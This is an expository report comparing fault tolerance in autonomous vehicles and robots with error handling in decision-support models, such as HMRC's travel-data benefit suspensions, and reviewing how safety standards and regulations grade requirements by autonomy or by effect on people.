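# Robustness and error handling in machine-learning systems that inform high-impact decisions

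## Decision-support models, autonomous machines and how failures arise

In machine learning, robustness is a system's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when its inputs, data or surroundings differ from what its builders expected. Error handling is what the system and the people around it do when an output is wrong. Much of the engineering knowledge about both comes from moving machines. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that computer-controlled physical systems still drive the state of the art in safety engineering. Many machine-learning models, however, control no physical system. They score benefit claims, rank patients or list suspects, and an official, doctor or police officer then makes the decision.

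A decision-support model is one whose output informs a decision that a person or institution formally makes. An autonomous machine is a vehicle or robot that acts on its own outputs without a person approving each action. A high-impact decision is one with a serious effect on someone's rights, income, health, liberty or safety. The first two definitions depend on who makes the decision or approves the action, not on the model's influence, which is how much a decision changes when the model's output changes.

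Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes while a driver supervises, and it relies on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog and airborne dust can degrade the camera image, so Tesla added software to detect the degradation and warn the driver. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating that software since October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software missed the degradation or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. In a July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA said the drivers may not have known that anything was wrong and asked how much time passes between the loss of visibility and the alert. The investigation was still open when the agency sent the letter, so the defect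 remains an allegation.

In the second case, a benefits agency relied on faulty data. In August 2025 the UK tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), began checking Child Benefit claims on a large scale against airline passenger records to find claimants who had moved abroad. The records had known gaps. They included people who had cancelled a trip shortly before travelling, and because they covered only flights, a parent who flew out and came home by ferry could appear never to have returned. By October HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. It later confirmed that 59% of them were eligible, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). HMRC used data matching rather than a learned model, and it told the auditors that staff made each suspension manually. But a learned model using the same records would be affected by the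 same gaps, and decision-support models also rely on software to flag a case and a person to act on it.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers have a common vocabulary for both kinds of trouble. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), gives the standard version. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, like a coding mistake in a branch of a program that no input has yet reached. An error can also cause no failure, because the system overwrites the wrong value in time or never uses it.

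Bloomfield and Rushby describe a crash that shows how a fault leads to errors and then to a failure. An Uber self-driving car's radar detected a person 5.6 seconds before impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the label from the car's lidar, a laser-based sensor, switched between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown". Because the label kept changing, the tracking software never established a trajectory for her, and the car hit her. The fault was a poor method of combining the sensors' readings, the errors were the shifting labels and the missing trajectory, and the failure was the collision.

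When a component fails, its failure is a fault for whatever depends on it, so whether a wrong output counts as a failure or an error depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. A wrong score is a failure of the scoring model, since scores are what the model delivers, but within the whole decision process (the model together with its data feeds, the staff who use it, the rules they follow and the appeals that exist) it is an error that has not yet reached anyone. The wider boundary is more useful here, because a claimant lives with the decision and may never learn the score. It also has good support in the literature. Avižienis and colleagues intend their definitions to be relevant to systems that include people and organisations, and Bloomfield and Rushby attribute many failures of complex systems to boundaries drawn too narrowly.

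In a decision-support system, a bad data feed is the fault, the wrong score is the error, and the wrong decision about a person is the failure.

Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* that "error" has different meanings in learning theory and dependability. In learning theory, an error is a distance between functions, for instance between the function a model ought to compute and the closest one it can represent. In dependability, an error is one particular wrong output or internal state, such as an incorrect score on one claim.

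Avižienis and colleagues define correct service by the system's function, not its written specification, so a system can meet its specification and still fail. For example, if an agency wants to find fraud but trains a model on which claims its staff investigated in the past, the model may predict investigations very well and still be wrong about fraud. Avižienis and colleagues also accept that failures can be disputable and that recognising one may take judgement. A collision is easy to recognise, but eligibility is harder to judge, and even HMRC's 59% is uncertain. HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, some of whom may have been eligible.

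### Detection and recovery

Fault tolerance means avoiding failures even when faults are present, and it consists of error detection and recovery. A detector can miss an error or raise a false alarm. If NHTSA's account is right, Tesla's degradation software missed errors or caught them too late for the warning to help.

Recovery takes one of three forms, for which Lussier, Chatila and colleagues, in *On Fault Tolerance and Robustness in Autonomous Systems*, give plain definitions:

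- **Rollback** returns the system to a saved state from before the error, as when a technician restores a database from last night's copy. It costs time and storage, and it suits tight real-time deadlines badly.
- **Rollforward** puts the system into a new state that is free of the detected error, often with reduced service. A car that loses a sensor and makes a safe stop has rolled forward.
- **Compensation** uses redundancy to get a correct result despite the error. Three computers calculate the same value, for example, and the majority answer prevails. The term has nothing to do with paying people money.

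All three deal with the error but leave its cause in place. Lussier and colleagues therefore include fault handling in recovery. Someone or something has to diagnose the fault, isolate it and reconfigure the system, or the same fault will cause another error.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish safe failures from unsafe ones. A train that breaks down and halts has failed safely, because operators can take it out of service with no one hurt. Engineers call this a safe state, meaning that the system can be left without serious harm while someone deals with the fault. The safe state of a benefits agency is less obvious. HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry, which protected public money if the claimant had left the country but harmed eligible families. When HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026, it gave claimants a month to prove eligibility before it stopped any money.

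### Reviewers as detectors, appeals as recovery

On this reading, the reviewer who sees the model's output before the decision is an error detector, and an appeal is a recovery mechanism. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this when they note that repair by people can count as fault tolerance within a larger system that includes those people.

In a 2024 pilot of HMRC's scheme, experienced staff looked up each flagged claimant in payroll records before making contact, and dropped the case if they found continuing work in the UK. This check removed 13% of the matches investigated. For the full rollout, HMRC had to use temporary staff and judged the check too complicated for them. It moved the check to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension, when it was too late to prevent a wrongful one.

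The travel data also changed at the same time, covering absences over five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC learned of this only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of records that matched had stayed much the same and nothing looked odd. The problem came to light around mid-October through a growing number of telephone calls from affected claimants and representations from members of Parliament.

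HMRC then ran a simplified payroll check on the open cases and automatically reinstated 5,327 payments by mid-November, about 22% of the total. The check could find these mistakes because payroll records do not share the gaps in airline records. Avižienis and colleagues point out more generally that redundancy helps only to the extent that the redundant parts are independent of the fault. Even a conscientious reviewer is poorly placed to catch a model's errors if they see only the data that misled it.

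HMRC backdated the reinstated payments, but this rollback restored only the money and could not undo the weeks a family had spent without it. An appeal has the same limit, and it also corrects only one case, leaving the data feed unchanged. HMRC addressed the fault separately by adding ferry and Channel Tunnel records to the travel data and excluding Northern Ireland claimants who had travelled to Ireland, many of whom return across a land border that the flight data did not cover.

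### An imaginary agency

Complete figures are seldom available for real cases, so this example is invented. A benefits agency uses a machine-learning model to score 100,000 claims a year, or 400 on each of 250 working days. Five per cent of the scores are wrong, which is 5,000 a year, or 20 each working day. A caseworker sees every score before deciding the claim.

Engineers measure a safeguard by its coverage, the probability that it works given that an error has occurred. Let *c* be the caseworkers' coverage, the share of wrong scores they catch and correct, and let *f* be the share of right scores that they mistakenly overturn. Then

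wrong decisions per year = 5,000 × (1 − *c*) + 95,000 × *f*

If caseworkers catch 80% of the wrong scores and never overturn a right one, 1,000 people a year receive a wrong decision. If they catch only 50%, 2,500 people do. Even a low false-alarm rate can add many wrong decisions, because right scores are so much more common than wrong ones. If caseworkers catch 80% of the wrong scores but also overturn 1% of the right ones, they add 950 wrong decisions to the 1,000 they miss.

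The formula is deliberately crude. It assumes that every wrong score the caseworker misses leads to a wrong decision, which may not happen if the score is only one of several considerations. It also uses yearly totals, as though the 20 wrong scores arrived evenly each day, but a broken data feed would bunch them together.

### How the two kinds of system seem to differ

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss decision-support systems for loans, job applications and sentencing separately from vehicles. They suggest that some of these systems may need only modest confidence in their dependability, because they pose no immediate, high-rate hazard to life or critical assets. This common intuition is a reasonable starting point, but it rests on several contrasts between the two kinds of system, each open to question.

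| | Autonomous machine | Decision-support model | Question to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Seconds from error to failure | Often days or weeks | Does anyone use the extra time to check? |
| Physical contact | A wrong output moves a vehicle or an arm | A wrong output changes a score or a list | Can the resulting decision do comparable harm? |
| Visibility of failure | A crash is usually plain at once | A wrong refusal looks like a correct one | Who would notice, and how soon? |
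| People reached | Those near the machine | Everyone the model scores | How many cases pass through the same fault? |
| Reversibility | Injury and death are permanent | The institution can change its decision | How much harm remains afterwards? |

The two real cases do not entirely fit the table. Cars can also share a fault, and S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reports that 3.2 million vehicles are under investigation. But each car has to meet glare or fog before the fault does any damage, whereas a bad data feed can spoil a whole batch of claims in one run. HMRC had weeks to check a case before stopping the money, but it moved its best check to the end because it lacked the staff. It was also slow to reverse its mistakes. On the National Audit Office's percentages, roughly 1,000 claimants whom HMRC eventually confirmed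 as eligible still had an open enquiry at the end of December, more than two months after the problem came to light.

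## How vehicles and robots handle faults

Engineers design a driverless car assuming that parts of it will fail while it is moving. For each part, they work out how the car would detect the failure, how much time it would have before someone could get hurt, and what state it should end up in. The following example, the loss of a forward lidar on a city street, uses invented but realistic timings.

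### From sensor loss to standstill

A car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a connector comes loose and its lidar stops working. The lidar normally sends ten scans a second, each with a serial number and a checksum, a short code used to detect corrupted data. A monitoring program marks the sensor as failed after two missed scans, or 0.2 s. The driving computer needs another 0.1 s to switch to a fallback plan and command the brakes. By then the car has travelled 15 m/s × 0.3 s = 4.5 m since the lidar stopped working.

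A dead sensor is easy to detect, but a lidar with mud on its window, or one knocked out of alignment by a minor bump, keeps sending scans at the right rate and in the right format even though the scans are wrong. To catch this, the software compares sensors that measure the same scene in different ways. If the radar reports a solid object 30 m ahead and the lidar reports open road, one of them is wrong. A car that relies on cameras alone, like the Teslas that NHTSA is investigating, has no second kind of sensor to compare against.

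The computers also need checks, and a common method is to run the same instructions in step on two processor cores. A circuit signals an error when their results differ. Comparing the results does not show which core is wrong, so both shut down and a second computer takes over, with its own power supply and connections to the brakes and steering.

How fast all this must happen depends on the **fault-tolerant time interval**, a term from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. It is the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The design has to satisfy

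detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval

Suppose the loss of lidar leaves the car heading 2° off the direction of its lane. At 15 m/s, it drifts sideways at 15 × sin 2°, or about 0.5 m/s. A 1.9 m wide car centered in a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m of space on each side, so it reaches the line after about 1.5 s. A system that detects the fault and reacts in 0.3 s does so well before then.

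A car travelling at 15 m/s that brakes at 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, takes 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 s and 15² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 28 m to stop. Including the 0.3 s before braking begins, it needs just over 4 s and about 33 m from fault to standstill, and for nearly all of that time it must still steer and avoid people. ISO 26262 calls this period emergency operation. A driverless car carries a second computer and overlapping sensors to get through it, even if it will never finish the journey on them. Stopping is harder at higher speeds because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 30 m/s on a motorway, the car travels 9 m in the same 0.3 s, then takes 7.5 s and 112.5 m to brake.

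The car also has to choose where to stop. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might pull onto the hard shoulder, slow gently to a stop and switch on its hazard lights, while a low-speed city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar might halt at once. Under proposed guidance for the UN's new driving rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car ends at a full stop with the parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space.

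Some of these places are safer than others. A car stopped in a traffic lane at night is less dangerous than one driving without its lidar, but other drivers can still hit it. Many cars stopping at once can also block a city's streets, as Waymo's driverless taxis did during a San Francisco power cut in December 2025.

### How ISO 26262 sets the level of rigour

Only some faults justify a second computer. Under ISO 26262, engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and give each one three ratings.

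| Rating | What engineers estimate | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | How badly people could be hurt | S1: light or moderate injuries | S3: life-threatening or fatal injuries |
| Exposure | How often the car is in a situation where the malfunction matters | E1: very rarely | E4: more than 10% of operating time |
| Controllability | How many drivers or other people involved could avoid the harm | C1: at least 99% | C3: fewer than 90% |

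The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level, or ASIL, from A to D. The standard uses a lookup table, but adding the three ratings gives the same result. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Losing the forward lidar in traffic could kill someone (S3), and the car is in traffic most of the time (E4). With no driver to step in, controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the highest class applies. If the car had an attentive driver, and at least 90% of drivers could take over in time, the controllability rating would fall to C2 and the class to C.

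ISO 26262 relaxes its requirements when a person can intervene, by an amount that depends on what share of people would succeed. The caseworkers in the imaginary benefits agency caught 80% of wrong scores, which would be too low to relax the requirements at all.

For ASIL D, the target is fewer than one random hardware failure that violates a safety goal per 100 million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ per hour). A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours, so a fleet that just meets the target could have four such failures a year for each safety goal. The standard also expects safety mechanisms to cover at least 99% of the hardware faults that could directly violate the goal, weighted by how often they occur. Manufacturers calculate these figures from data on component failures because no test drive could last long enough to demonstrate them.

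The hourly target applies only to hardware, because software does not wear out. A coding mistake is present from the day the car leaves the factory. ISO 26262 addresses such mistakes by setting requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test the software, and these requirements become stricter as the class rises. This works less well for a neural network, since nobody can completely specify what a cyclist looks like at dusk, and a car that meets every hardware target can still fail to recognise one.

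### Harm when nothing has broken

The Uber crash is an example of this problem, since the radar and lidar were both working. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which fall outside ISO 26262's definition of a malfunction. Its subject is the "safety of the intended functionality", meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while using a system that needs supervision.

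Engineers using ISO 21448 look for functional insufficiencies, such as a camera that loses contrast when it faces the sun, together with the triggering conditions that expose them, such as a low sun over a wet road. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. For known hazardous scenarios, they improve the design or restrict its use. Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with, and engineers search for them using simulation, long test drives and reports from cars already on the road. This search never finishes, so the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

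Restricting use means defining an **operational design domain**, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the draft UN rules require a manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other traffic. A robotaxi might operate only in one city, on roads with limits up to 60 km/h and never in dense fog. These restrictions shorten the list of hazards, but the car must detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions. A ban on driving in fog does little good if the software cannot measure fog. NHTSA alleges a similar problem with Tesla's detection of poor visibility.

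The idea of an operational design domain also applies to decision-support systems. HMRC in effect narrowed such a domain when it stopped using travel data on Northern Ireland claimants who had gone to Ireland, though it did so only after drawing wrong conclusions from the data.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two votes on matching texts. One text, UN Regulation No. 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition, as CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reported.

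Neither Regulation No. 185 nor the GTR is law everywhere yet. Regulation No. 185 was still formally a draft when the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the parties to the 1958 agreement object. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to put it into its own law. Sidley expected that the United States almost certainly would not. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published its own mandatory standard on 30 July 2026, which requires a car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the person responsible for taking over does not respond.

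The UN rules apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task within their domain. Driver-assistance systems fall under separate regulations, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), so the UN rules do not cover Tesla's supervised system.

According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative told the forum in March that regulators had chosen to focus more on how a manufacturer establishes safety than on pass-or-fail tests. The manufacturer must run a **safety management system**, the processes by which it controls risk from development until the vehicle leaves service, with internal and external audits. It must also produce a **safety case**, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. For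 example, the manufacturer might claim that the car can stop safely after losing any single sensor. The supporting argument would address detection, emergency operation and braking separately, and the evidence might include calculations like those above, simulations, and track tests in which engineers disconnect a sensor.

After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report problems to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, describes tiered reporting in its comments on the draft, with prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on wider trends. The vehicle must also record safety-relevant data so investigators can reconstruct incidents.

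The rules call the fallback's end state a **mitigated risk condition**. Some driving features rely on a "fallback user", who must resume driving when the system requests it, and others have none. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the system must check that user's readiness before handing over control. If no one responds, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition.

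Even so, a group including Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway has already proposed changes to the handover. According to summaries on GlobalAutoRegs, these would send the car straight to a mitigated risk condition when too little time remains for a safe transfer, and would require the user to be physically positioned to operate the controls. The concern is that a user who counts as available may still be unable to take over in time.

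Consumer Reports supports much of the framework but warns that a safety case could become an "unreviewed self-attestation", with the manufacturer alone deciding whether its car is safe enough. This risk is greatest in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA mostly steps in afterwards. In countries that approve vehicles before sale, an authority reviews the case. Consumer Reports also objects that the required safety level, that of "a competent and careful human driver", means little without objective criteria. The draft GTR set no numerical criteria. For instance, it required that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision" but did not set an acceptable collision rate.

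Where a car stops is another weak point. In an April 2026 proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering association SAE noted that the draft regulation did not require a report when a car reached a mitigated risk condition in an unsafe location, a term it did not define. Working groups have postponed to a second phase the question of what to do when the chosen stopping place contributes to a collision. That phase will also consider "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model performs the entire driving task. Japan has pointed out that investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident involving such a system.

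### Robots and protective stops

Faults are easier to handle in a factory robot than in a car, because the robot usually stands in one place and can stop in a fraction of a second. Its basic safety function is the protective stop, in which a safety circuit automatically halts the arm when someone opens a gate or crosses a light beam. The emergency stop is a separate function that a person triggers by pressing a button, and someone must reset it before work resumes.

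Engineers choose among three ways of stopping a robot arm. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the arm under control, then cuts power. A category 2 stop brakes the arm the same way but leaves the power on while a monitor checks that the arm stays still. Controlled braking can be safer than an instant power cut if the arm is carrying something heavy.

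Where people and robots share a space, the sensor has to trigger the stop while the person is far enough away for the robot to halt before contact. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If the robot needs 0.1 s to react and 0.4 s to stop, the person covers 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m in that time. An arm moving towards them at 1 m/s travels 0.1 m before it starts to brake and, if it slows evenly, another 0.2 m before it halts. The minimum separation is therefore 1.1 m, plus a margin for sensor error.

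The current editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, date from 2025. One part covers the robot itself, and the other covers its installation and use. The 2025 editions replace the idea of a collaborative robot with "collaborative applications", because an arm that can safely bump into someone is no longer safe once it holds a blade. The assessment therefore has to include the tool, the task and the people nearby. Similar reasoning supports assessing a scoring model together with the caseworkers and rules around it.

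The EU Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 and amended in 2026, puts similar principles into law. A fault in the hardware or logic of a control system must not lead to a hazardous situation. Under the 2023 text, if a machine's behaviour changes through learning, the control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. Manufacturers must make it possible to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and the data must remain available for a year.

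In many robot installations, safety does not depend on the learned model being right. A neural network may decide how to pick an object out of a bin, while a much simpler safety controller limits the arm's speed and stops it when someone comes too close. Engineers can analyse this controller thoroughly, and it works regardless of why the network chose a movement. Cars can only partly use this arrangement, because working out whether a path is clear is itself a hard perception problem. The arrangement is even harder to apply to benefit claims, since a simple check that could reliably spot every wrong decision would largely remove the need for the model.

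### Machines that cannot simply stop

A car can stop on the hard shoulder after a fault, but an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway, which can take hours over an ocean. Engineers call a system fail-operational if it continues to work after a fault, and fail-safe if it moves to a safe state such as a standstill. Certification rules for large airliners require any catastrophic failure condition to be extremely improbable, which regulators interpret as a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The rules also require that no single failure can cause such a condition.

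The Boeing 777 has three primary flight computers, each with three processing channels that use different makes of processor. If one channel fails, the others can still control the aircraft, and a design flaw in one make of processor is unlikely to affect all the channels.

Redundancy of this kind fails when one cause affects all the copies. In 2009 ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 over the Atlantic. All three probes had the same design, and their readings became unreliable together. The automation correctly detected the inconsistent speeds and disconnected the autopilot. Its fallback was the crew, who had to fly by hand at night, with confusing instruments and little time to understand what had happened. The probes started working again within about a minute, but the pilots stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half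 minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

Stopping a surgical robot is riskier than stopping a factory arm but safer than stopping an aircraft in flight. Freezing the arms prevents an unintended cut, but the patient is still under anaesthetic and an instrument may be gripping tissue. A safe design therefore has to let staff release and withdraw the instruments by hand. The staff in the room must be trained to do this and ready to finish the operation without the robot.

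### What the approach depends on

Vehicle and robot engineers have the advantage of dealing with physical hazards. A robot arm can strike, crush, cut or drop something, and a team can list most of the ways that might happen. The list for a car on open roads is much longer and never complete, so ISO 21448 includes a search for unknown scenarios.

Failures also tend to become visible within seconds. An engineer can compare the car's prediction that a lane was clear with what happened next. A crash has a time, a place and a recording, so in-service reporting can count crashes reliably. Consumer Reports wants manufacturers to report miles driven as well, because crash counts mean little without them.

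Finally, a vehicle or robot can often reach a safe state quickly. When it can't, as with an aircraft in flight, manufacturers pay for enough redundancy to keep it working until it reaches one.

HMRC's travel-data scheme had fewer of these advantages, but it had far more time to catch a fault before it did serious harm. A family that budgets from one payment to the next might have a few weeks before losing the money causes serious trouble, which is much longer than a car's fault-tolerant time interval, but HMRC took about two months to discover what was wrong.

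## Should requirements follow autonomy or the effect on people?

The main reason to think that decision-support models need less robustness and simpler error handling than autonomous machines is that people, such as caseworkers at a benefits agency, have more time to check the outputs. Another reason is cost, because an agency that cannot afford backup systems and long test programmes may keep using an older method that makes more mistakes than the model would.

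### The argument for lighter requirements

The argument has six premises. In their strongest form, they run as follows.

1. **A person stands between the output and its effect.** A score changes nothing until someone acts on it. A caseworker can ignore a score that makes no sense or telephone the claimant. When a car's software produces a wrong steering command, the wheels turn.
2. **Reviewers catch most errors.** They often have information that the model lacks. A doctor can see that a patient looks ill whatever the risk score, and a caseworker may hold a letter that nobody entered in the database. People and models also tend to make different mistakes, so someone who misjudges a fair number of cases alone can still be good at spotting a model's errors.
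3. **The errors that get through are few and scattered.** In the imaginary agency, caseworkers who catch 80% of the wrong scores leave 1,000 wrong decisions among 100,000 claims, or four each working day. If these fall on unrelated people at different times, an ordinary appeals office can cope with them.
4. **Staff notice faults in time.** Notice periods and payment cycles slow everything down. Analysts can compare this week's scores with last week's, and claimants complain when something goes wrong.
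5. **The institution has something safe to do meanwhile.** It can switch the model off, return to its previous procedure and keep existing payments running. An aircraft over an ocean has no such option.
6. **The institution can reverse wrong decisions.** It can restore a benefit with arrears, reconsider a loan or call a patient back for a scan. Nobody can reverse a fatal collision.

If all six conditions hold, an institution can accept a model that errs more often than a car's software and still do little harm. If a share *e* of the model's outputs is wrong and reviewers catch a share *c* of those errors, the share of wrong decisions is *e* × (1 − *c*), not counting correct outputs that reviewers mistakenly overturn.

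For a fixed share of wrong decisions, a reviewer who catches a share *c* of the model's errors therefore allows its error rate *e* to rise by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *c*). The model can err ten times as often if reviewers catch 90% of its errors, but only twice as often if they catch 50% and 1.25 times as often if they catch 20%. ISO 26262 takes a similar approach for cars. When an attentive driver lowers a hazard's rating from ASIL D to ASIL C, the target rate for random hardware failures becomes ten times higher.

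The harm from each wrong decision also matters:

harm per wrong decision = *k* × *T* + *r*

Here *k* is the harm done each week while the decision stands, *T* is the number of weeks until someone corrects it, and *r* is the harm that remains after the correction. Noticing faults early reduces *T*, a safe fallback reduces *k*, and a good appeals system reduces *r*. If the agency's 1,000 wrongly treated claimants wait eight weeks for a correction instead of two, they spend a combined 8,000 weeks without their money instead of 2,000, even though the model and the caseworkers perform no worse.

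The formulas treat these quantities as independent, but they often are not. When a broken data feed causes many errors at once, caseworkers have less time for each file, so *c* falls, and the appeals office develops a backlog, so *T* rises. The argument for lighter requirements therefore depends heavily on errors being spread out.

Regulators have mostly graded systems on only part of this calculation. When they base rules on autonomy, they assume that *c* is reasonably high wherever a person is involved, but when they base rules on effect, they concentrate on *k* and *r*, the damage a wrong decision does.

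### Rules that grade by autonomy or by the role of the output

The plainest rule based on autonomy comes from the 2019 *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission appointed. The less oversight a person can exercise over a system, "the more extensive testing and stricter governance" it needs. *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a summary by the law firm Kramer Levin, describes the group's three degrees of oversight. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision the system makes. A human on the loop takes part in the design and monitors the system in use. A human in command oversees the system's wider effects and decides whether to use it at all.

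The group's rule begins with "All other things being equal", a qualification that people easily drop when they repeat it. cep's *Ethics Guidelines for AI*, a policy brief from a European think tank, paraphrases the rule without the qualification. The omission matters because a system that ranks patients for surgery and one that recommends library books differ in much more than oversight. With the qualification, the rule does not justify testing the surgical system lightly just because a doctor sees the ranking.

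The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in developing the idea that requirements should follow autonomy. EASA (2026) described its scale for AI in aviation to a conference of aviation authorities in September. The scale runs from Level 0, where a system gathers and analyses information with no link to decisions, to Level 3, where it may operate with little or no human intervention. At Level 1 the system assists a person, who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2 the system can select and carry out actions itself while a person oversees it and can override it. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning adds requirements as the level rises, so a system that only augments a pilot's information has fewer to meet than one that shares decisions with the pilot. In June 2026 EASA published a proposed new edition that extends the guidance to Level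 3.

But the 2024 paper also grades each system by its safety criticality and describes the two scales as "rather independent". Even a system at the lowest level of assistance could be safety-critical. An airspeed display, for example, only informs the pilots, yet a wrong reading can endanger everyone on board. EASA initially ruled out machine learning in aircraft components at the two highest design assurance levels, and it made no exception for systems that only assist.

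EASA also says that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. EASA adds that placing a human in the loop is not enough by itself. This is the best version of the autonomy approach because it requires evidence that someone checks the outputs, not just that someone could. HMRC's full rollout would not have met this condition, because staff suspended payments before they looked at payroll records.

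Some medical software in the United States escapes regulation as a medical device altogether. Congress created the exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its interpretation on 6 January 2026, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports, then reissued the guidance later that month. According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software must meet four conditions:

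- It does not process medical images, or signals and patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a laboratory result or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- It is meant to let the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

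Hooper Lundy, a US health-law firm, notes that exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment options. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use.

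The FDA's examples also show that it considers how soon a predicted event would happen, as well as the role of the output. It does not intend to enforce device requirements against a program that predicts a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. But if the same program predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it. A doctor has less time to check an urgent warning, and a mistake is more likely to be fatal.

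The condition about independent review is the weak point, because it concerns what the software's maker intends and discloses. A maker can meet it by showing the doctor the inputs, the logic and the supporting studies, without measuring how often doctors notice that a recommendation is wrong. ISO 26262 at least requires engineers to estimate what share of drivers could avoid a crash.

The EU AI Act combines the two approaches. As Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, it sorts AI into four tiers by risk and lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring, deciding welfare eligibility and screening job applications. Systems for these uses must meet the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban, including the accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15.

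Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, including where it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts incoming letters by subject would probably qualify. The provider decides whether its own system is exempt and must document that decision.

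The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which in EU law means automatically evaluating aspects of a person such as their health, reliability or economic situation. The imaginary agency's scoring model would therefore almost certainly remain high-risk, even if a caseworker read every score.

A tool that summarises claimants' files is a harder case because it can influence a decision even though summarising looks like preparatory work and need not involve evaluating anyone. A caseworker with 40 files to finish may read only the summary, and if it omits a hospital letter, the claimant can lose a disability benefit. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar gap between formal role and influence in its SCHUFA judgment, which treats a credit score as a decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

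### Rules that grade by effect

The US government's rules for its own use of AI start instead from the effect on people. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, defines AI as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI can meet this definition with or without human oversight. The memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses includes the movements of robots and vehicles, the detection of benefit fraud, the identification of criminal suspects and medical diagnosis.

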